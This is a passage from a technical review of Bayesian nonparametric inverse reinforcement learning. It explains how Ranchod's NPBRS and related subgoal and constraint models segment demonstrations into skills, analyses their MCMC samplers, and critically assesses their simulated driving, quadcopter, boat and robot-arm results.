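Ranchod's example of a walker who must reach a flag while avoiding a swamp shows what a target state leaves out. Suppose a robot is on an open grid, with a square of swamp immediately to its east and the flag just beyond it. The robot can move north, south, east or west. The direct route takes two steps and crosses the swamp, while the shortest way round takes four, such as north, east, east, south. Reaching the flag pays 10 and ends the task. Let γ = 0.9 and τ = 2.

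If the reward depends only on the flag, a step east into the swamp has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A step north leaves the robot three moves from the flag, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Steps south and west have the same value as north. The softmax rule gives a probability of 0.91 to going east and 0.03 to going north, so a demonstrator who goes round the swamp appears to be making mistakes.

Now suppose entering the swamp gives a reward of −5. A step east is then worth −5 + 9 = 4, while a step north is still worth 7.29. The table also includes a third case, in which the robot cannot enter the swamp.

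| Reward | First step into the swamp | First step north | Whole northern detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Flag, and the swamp costs 5 | 0.0007 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Flag, and the swamp is forbidden | 0 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The penalty makes the northern detour about 58 times as probable. (The first step north stays below a half because the southern detour is just as good.)

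A model with target states can fit the detour by adding more targets. With one target at each corner of the detour and a third at the flag, the path has a probability of 0.75, which is higher than with the penalty because the corners also determine whether the path goes north or south. The prior discourages extra targets, but if several demonstrators take the same detour, the better fit can outweigh the prior.

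If the swamp moves one square north, the direct route becomes dry, but a robot that follows the old corners still goes north and walks through the swamp. With a reward that penalises swamp wherever it is, the robot goes directly to the flag. This only works if someone thought to include a feature for swamp in the state representation.

### Targets with constraints

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the target states and add constraints that may apply to only part of a demonstration. Their method, CBN-IRL, describes each state by a list of features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A constraint on feature f has the form

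|f(s) − f̂| ≤ ζ,

where f̂ is the feature's average over the steps assigned to that skill and ζ is the tolerance. The method removes every transition into a state that violates the constraint and rescales the remaining probabilities. It then computes Q-values for reaching the target under these altered dynamics and uses them in the usual softmax policy. The prior over skills is still Michini and How's, with no Markov chain.

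A constraint and a penalty lead to nearly the same predictions in the swamp example, but the predictions differ when the detour is much longer. If fences lengthened it to ten steps, going round would be worth 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 3.9, which is less than the 4 for wading through. A robot with the penalty would usually wade, while a robot with the constraint would walk round however long it took. That may be right if the constraint is there to prevent a collision, but too strict if it only prevents wet feet. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues for constraints more generally, on the grounds that a simple reward plus a few hard limits often describes behaviour more succinctly than a complicated reward.

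Park and colleagues compared their method with the target-only model on a task in which a simulated robot had to slide a clamp along a pipe. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe and was then tested from 100 starting poses on each of four pipes. The target-only model succeeded every time on the straight pipe and never on the three pipes with bends, whether it used a few targets or more than a dozen. With constraints, the robot succeeded at least 95 times out of 100 on every pipe. As in the moving swamp example, extra targets trace the old path, so they are of little use on a pipe with a different shape.

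The success is partly due to the researchers' choice of features. These included the clamp's distance from the pipe's centreline and the angle between clamp and pipe, and keeping both within tolerance is right for a pipe of any shape. The method also assumes that the demonstration satisfies every constraint, so if a demonstrator entered the swamp even once, that would count as evidence against a constraint to avoid swamps.

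Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, also point out that because the constraints work by blocking transitions between states, they can apply to the position and orientation of the robot's hand but not to the force with which it presses. That rules out many contact tasks. Their own method describes each skill by a subgoal and by typical ranges of features, including force.

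### Rewards built from features

The most flexible models in this family give each skill a reward of the form

R_z(s) = θ_z · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the state's features and θ_z their weights for skill z. With one feature for the flag and one for the swamp, the weights 10 and −5 reproduce the penalty example. A single positive weight gives back a subgoal, and a very large negative weight behaves much like a constraint.

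This form also covers aims that have no end point. One of Ranchod's simulated drivers keeps to the right-hand lane and leaves it only to avoid a collision, so no single target state describes the task. A second version of Michini and How's model can partly describe this task, because its target is the set of all states with the same feature values, for example "in the right lane with no collision". But every state outside that set gives zero reward, so hitting a car is no worse than driving in the left lane.

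A weighted sum also cannot express some preferences without the right features. Suppose a demonstrator always stays two metres from a wall. If the only feature is distance from the wall, a positive weight rewards getting as far away as possible and a negative weight rewards getting as close as possible, so no weight makes two metres the best distance. A constraint can express this preference by setting f̂ to two metres. A reward function needs a feature that peaks at two metres, and the analyst has to supply it.

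This may help explain another result of Park and colleagues. They tested ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which fits one feature-based reward to the whole demonstration, on the same pipes. The robot succeeded almost every time on the straight pipe and the one with a 90-degree bend, 39 times out of 100 with a 180-degree bend, and never with several bends. But the method learned from only one demonstration and could not change its reward along the way, so this is not a fair test of the switched models.

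A simple reward can also do well on a task that does not fit it. Michini and How generated five short demonstrations from a random weighted sum of six distance features. This reward suits the methods they compared against and violates the assumptions of their own subgoal model, which still matched the demonstrator's actions as well as the others did. But they counted mismatches only at the states the demonstrator visited. A set of targets along the path can score well on that measure and still lead to bad actions a few squares away, as it would with the swamp.

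These kinds of reward are not always clearly distinct. *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning From Demonstration* (Michini, Walsh and colleagues, 2015) extended the subgoal approach to continuous states by representing rewards with Gaussian processes, which are flexible functions that don't require a fixed formula. Ranchod nevertheless describes the rewards in this line of work as limited to reaching particular states.

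### What the planning costs

All these models need Q-values, and computing a set of Q-values means solving a planning problem. More expressive models take more computation, mostly because they require solving more of these problems.

Michini and How limit the number of candidate subgoals by assuming that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal, even if not by the best route. The candidates are then just the states in the recording, and the computer can solve one planning problem for each of them in advance. In their comparison, which used five demonstrations of 15 actions, this meant at most 75 planning problems. Solving them took 15.3 seconds, after which each iteration took 0.21 seconds. The other methods took less than a second to set up but had to plan again at every iteration, which took between 1.16 and 3.27 seconds. By 20 iterations, when all but the slowest method had converged, the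 subgoal model had used about 20 seconds and the two faster alternatives about 24 and 33. These times are only a rough guide because the Matlab programs were unoptimised. The advantage should grow when the state space is large and the demonstrations are short.

With constraints, each combination of target and limits is a separate planning problem. If five features can each have ten values of f̂, there are 100,000 combinations for every target. To avoid this, CBN-IRL applies either all the constraints on the features it considers or none of them. It also computes Q-values in advance for a grid of feature values and uses those for the nearest grid point. Willibald and Lee note that someone still has to set the tolerance for each feature beforehand. Their method infers the feature ranges separately from the Q-values, so adding a feature does not add planning problems.

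A general reward has continuous weights, so there is no finite list of candidates to work through in advance. NPBRS reruns IRL for each skill whenever a proposed change alters which steps belong to it, and each run involves planning. Ranchod acknowledges that this takes a lot of computation. The original method also requires known dynamics and a small, discrete set of states. The drinks robot has far too many states for that. Even if each of its seven joints could move through only 90 degrees in steps of five, the arm would have 19⁷ positions, and the gripper being open or closed would double that to about 1.8 billion states.

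To handle robots, Ranchod switched to an IRL method that plans only a limited number of steps ahead. This makes sparse rewards a problem. If the coffee is beyond the planning horizon and only reaching it is rewarded, all sixteen commands have the same value and the softmax policy chooses at random. He therefore used features that rise smoothly towards each object, and made these bumps artificially wide so that the planner could detect them from far away. Because the reward's shape is partly chosen to suit the planner, a skill that rewards being anywhere near the coffee doesn't necessarily mean that the operator cared about being near it.

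He also learned the dynamics from the demonstrations instead of requiring them in advance, using decision trees to predict how each action changes each state variable. This is reasonable because all the skills share the same dynamics, so every segment helps in learning them. In a simulated task where a quadcopter flew past hoops, the learned model predicted about 88 per cent of individual variables correctly, but the complete next state only about 47 per cent of the time. The segmentation was still nearly as good as with the true dynamics. However, learned dynamics are least reliable in states the demonstrators never visited, which is where a reward meant to work in new situations has to be used.

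Repeated planning still limits the size of the problems these methods can handle. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) run a planner inside their sampler, which they tested on a ten-by-ten grid. They group demonstrations by expert and do not divide them into segments. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a model that does divide demonstrations. They prove that their fitting procedure splits into a separate reward problem for each aim, each with a closed-form solution. The work needed to assign aims to time steps is then proportional to the number of time steps times the number of aims.

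## How are boundaries, skills and rewards inferred together?

NPBRS infers segments and rewards together because each depends on the other. It starts with a crude guess at both and keeps revising it. The current guess is always one complete explanation of the recordings, consisting of the number of skills, the skills available in each recording, a skill label for every time step, and a reward for every skill. Each iteration proposes a changed explanation and keeps either the new one or the old one.

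This is the general scheme of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). If the rules for proposing and accepting changes meet certain conditions, the chain visits each explanation, in the long run, in proportion to its posterior probability (its probability given the prior and the data). The analyst can then estimate how uncertain the answer is from the visited explanations. For example, if a quarter of them place a boundary at step 6, the probability of a boundary there is about a quarter. Ranchod adapted his sampler from the BP-AR-HMM, using IRL where the original fits a rule of motion.

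### Starting with one skill

Suppose a walker on a large open grid takes four steps north, three steps east and three steps south. The reward can depend on two features, nearness to the north-east corner and nearness to the south-east corner. The walker seems to have headed first for the north-east corner and then for the south-east one, but the steps east bring both corners closer, so we can't tell from them when the walker switched.

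NPBRS first assigns every time step to a single skill, A, and runs maximum entropy IRL on all of them. This method looks for a reward whose policy produces, on average, the same feature totals as the demonstrator, without adding preferences that the recordings don't support. In an MDP, the computer plans with the current reward weights, compares the policy's expected totals with the recorded ones, raises the weights of features whose expected totals are too low, lowers the others, and repeats.

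We can roughly estimate the result by assuming that the value of a step depends only on the progress it makes towards each corner. The ten recorded steps moved the walker one step north and three steps east overall. The highest-entropy policy with that average progress goes north with probability 0.28, south with 0.18, east with 0.42 and west with 0.12. Under this policy, the ten steps have a probability of 0.28⁴ × 0.18³ × 0.42³, or about 2.7 in a million.

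Without the shortcut, NPBRS computes long-run values by value iteration, which applies the equation for Q from the previous section repeatedly until the values stop changing. The softmax rule then turns the values into action probabilities.

### Proposing a birth

A birth move creates a new skill, B, and bases it on a piece of the recordings, such as the walker's last three steps. NPBRS then runs IRL separately on the steps assigned to each skill, A and B. Suppose this gives A a reward for approaching the north-east corner and B a reward for approaching the south-east corner. Each skill's policy gives a probability of 0.48 to each of the two directions that lead towards its corner, and 0.02 to each of the other two.

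The first sampler for the BP-AR-HMM drew each new skill's parameters at random from the prior. With 12 joint angles, a linear rule of motion has 222 parameters, and a random draw of that many almost never describes the movements better than the skills already fitted to the data. The sampler therefore rejected nearly every new skill it proposed. Fox and colleagues later fitted each new skill to a randomly chosen window of the recording before proposing it. This fit is only a starting estimate, because the relabelling that follows can give the skill time steps outside the window and take away steps inside it.

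A death move removes a skill and gives its time steps to the remaining skills. In the BP-HMM, births and deaths apply to skills that only one recording has on its list. Other recordings adopt or drop a skill through a separate move that flips one entry of a list between 0 and 1. If one of eight recordings has the coffee skill, the prior probability that any given other recording has it is 1/8. The prior odds are 7 to 1 against adopting it, so unless adding the skill makes that recording at least seven times as probable, the sampler will reject the flip some or most of the time.

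### Drawing the labels

Once the sampler has two rewards, it relabels the time steps. Even ten steps and two skills allow 1,024 labellings, but a method called forward filtering and backward sampling can draw one with the correct probability without listing them all.

The forward pass goes through the recording from the beginning and computes a weight wₜ(k) for each skill k at each step t:

wₜ(k) = P(aₜ | sₜ, k) × Σⱼ wₜ₋₁(j) p(k | j).

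The sum covers the ways the walker could have reached skill k at this step, either by staying in k or by switching from another skill j. The factor in front is the softmax probability of the recorded action under skill k. At step 1, the probability of starting in skill k replaces the sum. Once rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are the probabilities of the skills given the actions up to step t. The number of multiplications grows with the number of steps times the square of the number of skills, so 500 steps and eight skills need about 32,000, which takes a computer almost no time.

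Let both skills have a staying probability of 0.92, and let the walker be equally likely to start in either. The forward pass gives the third column of this table.

| Step | Direction | Probability of A, given the steps so far | Probability of A, given all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | north | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 5 | east | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 6 | east | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 7 | east | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 8 | south | 0.11 | 0.01 |
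| 9 | south | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At step 7 the forward pass gives A more weight, because it has not yet reached the steps south. The backward pass uses that later evidence. It draws a label for the last step from the final weights and then works back, choosing each earlier label j with probability proportional to wₜ(j) p(k | j), where k is the label drawn for the next step. Suppose it has drawn B for step 8. At step 7, A then has a weight of 0.79 × 0.08 and B a weight of 0.21 × 0.92, so A has a probability of 0.25. If B is drawn at step 7, A has a probability of 0.33 at step 6, and if B is drawn at step 6 too, A has a probability of 0.49 at step 5.

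Those probabilities of roughly a quarter, a third and a half spread the switch almost evenly over four possible times. It is easy to check that, if there was exactly one switch from A to B and B's first step was 5, 6, 7 or 8, the four times are exactly equally probable. Each of the four labellings starts in A, stays in the same skill eight times and switches once, so its prior probability is

½ × 0.92⁸ × 0.08.

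Each of the four labellings also gives the recorded actions a probability of 0.48¹⁰. All four assign steps 1 to 4 to A and steps 8 to 10 to B, and a step east has a probability of 0.48 under either skill. The labellings have the same prior and the same likelihood, so each has a posterior probability of ¼, and more iterations cannot change that.

The result depends on the two skills having the same staying probability. If A's were 0.96 and B's 0.88, each ambiguous step assigned to A instead of B would multiply the labelling's probability by 1.09, making the latest switch about 1.3 times as probable as the earliest. That would be a weak reason to prefer a late boundary, and it would come from the prior on how long skills last rather than from the walker's actions.

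Fox and colleagues run the two passes in the opposite directions, filtering from the end and sampling from the beginning, which gives draws from the same distribution. In his text, Ranchod describes drawing the whole label sequence at once with a variant of this procedure, but his diagram of an iteration shows a simpler rule that assigns each step to the skill that makes its action most probable. For the walker, that rule would label the steps north and south correctly but leave the run of steps between them in three-way ties. Because the rule ignores the staying probability, a single odd action could also split a segment in two.

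### Accepting or rejecting

After relabelling, NPBRS runs IRL again on each skill's new set of steps and compares the proposed explanation with the old one. For the walker, the recorded steps now have a probability of 0.48¹⁰, 244 times their probability with a single skill.

But adding the second skill makes the label sequence less probable. With only one skill, the sequence has a probability of 1 because there is nothing to switch to. With two skills, a particular sequence that starts in A and switches once has a probability of ½ × 0.92⁸ × 0.08, or 0.021. This reduces the advantage from 244 to about 5, before including the beta process's penalty for a longer list of skills.

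A standard MCMC sampler makes the decision by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It accepts the new explanation with probability ρ, or with certainty if ρ is greater than 1, where

ρ = [p(new) / p(old)] × [q(old | new) / q(new | old)].

Here p is the joint probability of the data and the explanation, and q is the probability of proposing one explanation from the other. The second bracket corrects for changes that are easier to propose than to undo. For example, the sampler of Fox and colleagues always proposes a birth for a recording that has no skill of its own. Once the recording has one, the sampler proposes the matching death with probability ½, which contributes a factor of ½ to ρ for the birth.

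Ranchod describes the NPBRS decision in words, as a comparison of the two models' likelihoods. If "likelihood" means only the probability of the actions, the comparison omits the prior, including the factor of 0.021, and the walker's second skill gets the full advantage of 244.

In his diagram, going from one skill to two takes four runs of IRL, two before the relabelling and two after, in addition to the initial run for A. If each run needs 50 rounds of planning and adjusting the weights, a single proposal requires solving 200 planning problems, and the algorithm may then reject it.

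### Is it still sampling from the posterior?

In the BP-AR-HMM, refitting a skill takes little computation because the prior on the motion parameters is conjugate. This means that the distribution updated with the data has the same mathematical form as the prior, with different constants. The algorithm computes the new constants by summing products of successive positions over all the steps assigned to the skill.

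Conjugacy also makes it possible to average over the parameters exactly. If Y is the data assigned to one skill and θ its parameters, the quantity

m(Y) = ∫ p(Y | θ) p(θ) dθ

has a closed formula. Fox and colleagues use it to score an explanation by its lists and labels alone, whatever the parameters may be. As they point out, this is what allows a fair comparison between explanations with different numbers of skills. The average also carries a built-in penalty for extra skills. A new skill brings new parameters, most possible values of which fit badly, and the bad fits drag the average down unless the data really call for the skill.

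There is no such formula for reward weights, because each new set of weights changes the Q-values through a planning problem. IRL returns a single reward for each skill, the best it can find, and NPBRS treats that reward as if it were known. The penalty for extra parameters disappears. A common approximation to it, the Bayesian information criterion, charges half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter. For the walker, two more weights and ten observations would cost a factor of 10, which is twice what remained of the second skill's advantage. (Adding up the four equally good switching times would put it ahead again, by a factor of about 2.)

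As Ranchod describes it, NPBRS is not a valid sampler from the posterior over skills, labels and rewards. The label draws are exact if the rewards are fixed and the sampler uses the forward and backward passes. But a valid sampler would also draw the rewards from their posterior, or average over them, and would include their prior and proposal probabilities in ρ. NPBRS uses the best-fitting rewards instead, so its chain does not visit explanations in proportion to their probability.

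NPBRS also fits and scores reward weights with different models. Maximum entropy IRL fits the weights using a probability distribution over paths, whereas NPBRS scores actions with a softmax over Q-values computed by value iteration. The weights that fit best under the first model may not score best under the second, so refitting a skill to the same labels can lower its score.

NPBRS is better thought of as a randomised search for a good explanation of the demonstrations. That can be enough to produce a segmentation and a usable set of rewards, which is what Ranchod wanted. But an analyst can't report how often the chain put a boundary at step 6 as the probability of a boundary there.

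In principle, a valid sampler could draw the reward weights along with everything else, because Bayesian IRL puts a prior on rewards and treats the demonstrator's behaviour as evidence about them. The sampler would have to solve a planning problem for every set of weights it tries. Michini and How's subgoals avoid most of this computation, because the list of possible subgoals is finite and a sampler can compute the probability of each one and draw exactly.

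### Splitting and merging skills

Births, deaths and single flips change one recording at a time, and some mistakes are very hard to correct that way. Suppose the sampler treats reaching for the coffee as two different skills, one in three of the drink recordings and the other in two more. To remove the duplicate, it has to reassign recordings one by one. Both skills remain in the library until the last recording has moved, so until then the explanation is penalized for the change without the benefit of a smaller library.

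In 2012, Hughes, Fox and Sudderth, in *Effective Split-Merge Monte Carlo Methods for Nonparametric Models of Sequential Data*, introduced moves that change many recordings at once. A move starts by choosing two recordings at random and picking a skill from each. If the two picks are different skills, the sampler proposes merging them, and if they are the same skill, it proposes splitting it. Picking blindly would waste most proposals, since few pairs of skills make a sensible merger. The sampler therefore favours pairs for which

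m(Y₁, Y₂) / [m(Y₁) m(Y₂)]

is large, which means that one skill accounts for the combined data better than two separate ones. It also arranges for two thirds of the picks to be splits whenever the second recording has the skill picked from the first.

To split a skill, the sampler starts one new skill from each of the two recordings. It then goes through the other recordings that had the old skill, in random order. It gives each recording one or both of the new skills, depending on how well they fit it, and then redraws its labels. The sampler updates its estimates of both skills after each recording, so earlier decisions affect later ones. A merger is simpler because every recording that had either skill gets the combined one, and the sampler only needs to redraw the labels.

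Hughes and colleagues tested merging on simulated data with eight true behaviours, starting from an explanation that contained two copies of each. With both motion models and simple Gaussian models, every run that used split-merge moves got down to eight behaviours, the fastest within five minutes. No run without them did so within an hour. Births fitted to a window of data were the fastest way to create missing behaviours. Because the two kinds of move are useful for different things, the researchers then combined them.

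The second bracket of ρ can still block good mergers. Undoing a merger means splitting the skill again and giving every recording exactly the skills it had before. Each recording can end up with the first new skill, the second, or both, so ten recordings allow 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, outcomes. The probability of returning to the right one may be tiny, and then the sampler rejects the merger even though it would improve the explanation. Fox and colleagues therefore raise the second bracket to a power that starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first several thousand iterations. Until the power reaches 1, their algorithm is a search, like NPBRS, and not a valid sampler, so only the samples from that point on should count.

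NPBRS also uses the split-merge moves, but the calculations behind them don't carry over directly. Hughes and colleagues state that the joint probability in ρ is tractable only for models with conjugate priors. For other models, a proposal must include parameter values for the new skills, and the sampler must account for the probability of proposing them. The ratio used to pick promising mergers also has no closed form for rewards. With eight skills in the library, scoring the seven possible partners of one skill would take seven more runs of IRL before the algorithm proposed anything.

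Similar moves exist for the other prior. *A Split-Merge MCMC Algorithm for the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (Wang and Blei, 2012) develops them for grouped data, such as collections of documents. A later sampler, *Particle Gibbs Split-Merge Sampling*, avoids computing an acceptance ratio. That would simplify sampling for a reward-based model, but evaluating how well each candidate reward explains the actions would still require planning.

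### Does the starting point matter?

A sampler mixes well if it moves freely among the plausible explanations, so that its starting point eventually stops mattering. The older sampler for the BP-AR-HMM mixed badly. Hughes and colleagues ran each version of the sampler 20 times for ten hours on six recordings of people exercising. When the version with births from the prior started with a single behaviour, it never added another. It did better when it started with five separate behaviours for every recording, but it then stayed stuck with several versions of the same exercise.

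The combined sampler did best when it started from a single behaviour. Its best run disagreed with the human annotators on 22 per cent of the time steps, compared with 30 per cent in the earlier published result. It also handled 124 recordings, in which it found 33 behaviours. At five behaviours per recording, the older method would have started with 620 and had to merge most of them one flip at a time.

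NPBRS also starts from a single skill, so it relies on births and splits to find the others. In his first simulations, Ranchod ran the sampler ten times for 40 minutes each and kept the segmentation with the highest log likelihood. Several runs are a sensible precaution, because if each has a one in five chance of finding a good explanation, ten have an 89 per cent chance of finding it at least once. But this only helps if the good explanation also has the highest log likelihood of the ten.

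Hughes and colleagues rank their runs by joint probability, which includes the prior. The likelihood of the actions alone tends to be higher for runs with more skills. A larger library can always match the fit of a smaller one by leaving the extra skills unused or giving two skills the same reward, and it can usually fit slightly better. Choosing the final run by likelihood therefore weakens the beta process's protection against needless skills. NPBRS did find more skills than the simulated demonstrators had, though there are other reasons for that as well.

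Keeping only one run also hides how much the runs agree. For the walker, the chosen run would put the boundary at step 5, 6, 7 or 8 without showing that the other three times were just as good. Comparing the ten segmentations would show which boundaries vary between runs. Some of that variation would come from real ambiguity and some from runs that got stuck, and the two are hard to tell apart when the runs come from a search rather than a valid sampler.

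### Learning the dynamics

Planning requires the transition probabilities T, which nobody can simply write down for a real robot. Ranchod considered IRL methods that do without a model of the dynamics. One needs more samples from the environment, which a fixed set of recordings can't supply. Another learns a reward and approximate dynamics in separate stages, and he adopted this separation. His version of NPBRS learns T once, before segmentation begins, and uses that estimate in every later run of IRL.

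The learning method comes from Reinforcement Learning with Decision Trees. A decision tree predicts an outcome by checking a series of conditions on the state and the action, such as whether the command was "turn the elbow up" and whether the joint is near its limit. The method grows several trees for each state variable and averages their predictions to get probabilities for the outcomes. Because the trees predict changes, they can learn that a command adds five degrees to a joint's angle and apply this at angles that never occurred in the recordings. A table of states and outcomes would have no entry for those angles.

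The original algorithm tries out actions where its predictions are uncertain, whereas NPBRS can learn only from what the demonstrators did. It helps when demonstrators switch aims, because they then encounter more situations. A driver who always keeps to the right-hand lane provides little data about what happens on the left. In Ranchod's simulations, the dynamics learned from drivers who switched among aims were more accurate than those learned from drivers with a single aim.

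Errors in the learned dynamics affect the segmentation only through the rewards and Q-values. If the errors distort the values for two skills similarly, the forward pass may still distinguish the skills. Executing a skill requires more accurate dynamics, because a robot that plans with a wrong prediction ends up in a different state from the one it planned to reach.

### Planning a few steps ahead

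For continuous states, Ranchod replaces maximum entropy IRL with receding-horizon IRL, a method by MacGlashan and Littman. From each recorded state, the planner adds up only the rewards it could collect within a fixed number of steps, so the horizon moves along with the demonstrator. IRL then uses these short-range values to fit the reward weights to the recorded actions. The steps for proposing skills and labelling the recordings stay the same.

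The planner looks ahead by sparse sampling. From the current state it tries every action, draws a few possible next states for each from the dynamics, and repeats this from each of those states until it reaches the horizon. The amount of work depends on the number of actions, the number of draws and the depth, but not on how many states exist. It grows very quickly with depth. With the drinks robot's 16 commands and a single draw for each, looking three steps ahead means 4,096 paths, and five steps means more than a million.

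Five commands can turn a joint by at most 25 degrees, so a container on the far side of the table may be beyond the planner's horizon, which is why Ranchod made the reward features so wide. A short horizon also affects what a fitted reward means. If the planner could look only one step ahead, the reward would have to favor each recorded action for its immediate result, and would in effect describe the route. With a longer horizon, a reward for the destination can be enough, because the planner computes the route.

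## What did these models recover in simulation?

NPBRS can return a poor explanation, so it needs testing on demonstrations whose true skills the experimenter knows. In a simulation, the experimenter can write several reward functions, train an agent on each, and join pieces of the agents' behaviour, recording every switch. Ranchod and colleagues published two such tests in 2015. Ranchod repeated them in his 2017 thesis and added two more.

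### Driving and flying with changing aims

In the driving test, a car travels along a three-lane highway faster than all the other traffic. At each step it can move one lane left, move one lane right, or stay where it is, and it can also use the empty verge on either side. The state consists of the car's lane or verge and the distance to the nearest car in each of the three traffic lanes. Each distance has six possible values, so there are 1,080 states.

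Ranchod trained three agents, each with a different reward function. The first earned 500 points for every car it hit. The second earned 10 points for each step in the right-hand lane and lost 500 for hitting a car, and the third did the same for the left-hand lane. He then made 16 demonstrations of 500 steps each by following one agent at a time, with a 2 per cent chance at each step of switching reward functions.

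The quadcopter test has a similar structure. A simulated drone moves down a corridor at a fixed speed and can go up, down, left or right within a three-by-three grid. Hoops come towards it in six possible arrangements. One agent earns 500 points for each hoop it flies through. The other two lose 500 points for each hoop, but one earns 10 for each step in the top row and the other earns 10 for each step in the bottom row.

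Ranchod compared different definitions of a skill, keeping the prior and the sampler the same. One alternative defined skills by rewards for reaching a single state, and another by linear rules of motion. He also fitted one reward to all the demonstrations without segmenting them. The sampler ran ten times for 40 minutes each.

To score a method, he replayed its skills on the original demonstrations, switching skills wherever the inferred labels changed, and counted the points under the true reward active at each moment. The linear rules have no score because they describe motion but don't specify actions. The table gives average scores per demonstration.

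| | Demonstrator | NPBRS | Single-state subgoals | One reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: points | 39,093 | 37,832 | −5,660 | −14,453 |
| Driving: switches | 7.1 | 9.2 | 45.1 | 0 |
| Quadcopter: points | 82,616 | 79,501 | −30,045 | 139 |
| Quadcopter: switches | 6.8 | 9.5 | 89.0 | 0 |

NPBRS scored 97 per cent of the demonstrator's points in the driving test and 96 per cent in the quadcopter test. The single reward function did badly because the aims conflict. Two of the three driving aims penalise collisions and the third rewards them, so if all three apply equally often, a driver that hits cars at a steady rate loses twice as many points as it gains.

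Single-state subgoals were unlikely to work in the quadcopter test because a state there includes the next four hoop arrangements as well as the drone's position. If the six arrangements are equally likely, a particular sequence of four comes up about once in 1,296 steps, and a demonstration has only 500. Ranchod also suspects that this randomness caused the poor results, and he warns against concluding that subgoal methods would fail on tasks that suit them. A fairer comparison would have used the version of Michini and How's model in which a subgoal is a set of states with the same features, such as all the states in which the drone is inside a hoop.

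Neither alternative method is hard to beat. If each driving aim is in force a third of the time, a driver who always kept to the right-hand lane and avoided every car would earn up to 1,700 points, far more than either method earned. The comparison shows that modeling these demonstrations takes something more flexible than one reward or a few single-state targets, but it doesn't show how close NPBRS comes to the best available method.

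### What the points can hide

Hitting cars, one of the three aims, earned the demonstrator at least 34,000 of its 39,093 points, because keeping to a lane can earn at most 5,000 points in 500 steps. Confusing the two lane-keeping aims loses only 10 points per step, because both avoid collisions. NPBRS fell 1,261 points short of the demonstrator. It could have lost that many by missing two or three cars, or by driving in the wrong lane for 126 steps, about a quarter of the demonstration.

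The problem is worse in the quadcopter test, where the shortfall of 3,115 points equals about 311 steps in the wrong row. With each aim active a third of the time, the demonstrator would have spent about 333 steps trying to fly high or low. A model could therefore have flown low almost every time it should have flown high, and vice versa, and still have matched NPBRS's score.

Ranchod's sample segmentations keep the two aims apart, which suggests that NPBRS did not make this mistake. In one driving demonstration with eight true segments, the inferred sequence matches the true one except that NPBRS split the first segment in two. It also used three different skills for hitting cars. The remaining errors are mostly small shifts at the boundaries, where both skills lead to the same action, as with the walker's steps east.

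One of Ranchod's two criteria for success is the position of the switches, but he gives no numerical score for it. The tables give only the number of switches, and a segmentation could have the right number in the wrong places. Readers have to judge the positions from a few samples that he describes as typical.

### Learned dynamics, a boat and a simulated arm

In the first tests, the program had access to the true dynamics. For the thesis, Ranchod repeated both tests with dynamics learned from the demonstrations, and ran the true-dynamics version again for comparison. He then ran two tasks with continuous states, using the IRL method that plans only a few steps ahead.

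One of these is a version of the driving task on a river. A boat moves at constant speed and can turn 10 degrees either way or hold its heading. The three aims are to stay well away from other boats, to ram them while preferring the left side of the river, and to ram them while preferring the right. Ranchod made eight demonstrations of 500 steps, again switching between aims at random.

The other task uses a simulated robot arm with the same sixteen commands as the drinks robot. The arm picks up two objects in turn, carries each to a third location and puts it back, as a person would with coffee and sugar. There are five true skills: moving to each of the three locations, opening the gripper and closing it. In this task, the demonstrator switched skills when it reached a goal rather than at random.

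| Points per demonstration | Demonstrator | NPBRS, true dynamics | NPBRS, learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 39,093 | 37,554 | 35,418 |
| Quadcopter | 82,616 | 79,488 | 78,235 |
| Boat | 20,225 | 17,724 | 16,111 |
| Robot arm | 82,616 (doubtful) | 62,314 | 22,112 |

Learning the dynamics lowered scores surprisingly little in the first three tests, but a more accurate learned model did not always mean a smaller loss. In the driving test the model predicted about 80 per cent of complete next states correctly, compared with 47 per cent in the quadcopter test, yet the driving score fell by nearly 6 per cent and the quadcopter score by less than 2 per cent. The loss presumably depends on whether the model's errors change which action looks best.

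Ranchod suggests that the boat did well because the program learned the dynamics and the skills from the same recordings, so the dynamics were most accurate where the skills took the boat. If he is right, replaying the skills on those recordings makes learned dynamics look better than they would in new situations.

The demonstrator's score in the arm test, 82,616, is identical to its score in the quadcopter test. Two unrelated tasks with different rewards are very unlikely to produce the same five-digit average, so one of the entries may be a copying error. If the arm score is correct, NPBRS earned 75 per cent of the demonstrator's points with the true dynamics and 27 per cent with the learned ones. Whether or not it is correct, NPBRS scored about 65 per cent lower with the learned dynamics than with the true ones.

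The number of switches barely changed, from 9.1 per demonstration with the true dynamics to 8.6 with the learned ones. The actual number was 9. Ranchod takes this contrast as a sign that inaccurate dynamics harm planning more than segmentation, but his sample segmentation with the learned dynamics contains some errors. Closing the gripper was also hard to tell apart from carrying an object, because the reward for carrying includes keeping the gripper closed.

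### Too many skills

NPBRS found more skills than the demonstrator had in every test.

| Test | True skills | Inferred, true dynamics | Inferred, learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 2015 | 3 | 7.8 | – |
| Driving, 2017 | 3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Quadcopter, 2015 | 3 | 8.2 | – |
| Quadcopter, 2017 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Boat, 2017 | 3 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| Robot arm, 2017 | 5 | 15.4 | 10.8 |

The repeated tests give some idea of how reliable these averages are. The demonstrator's points and switches are the same in both years, so Ranchod probably used the same demonstrations. The program also had the true dynamics both times, but the average rose by 1.7 skills in the driving test and fell by 2.2 in the quadcopter test. Each figure is an average over ten runs, and Ranchod gives no standard deviations, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

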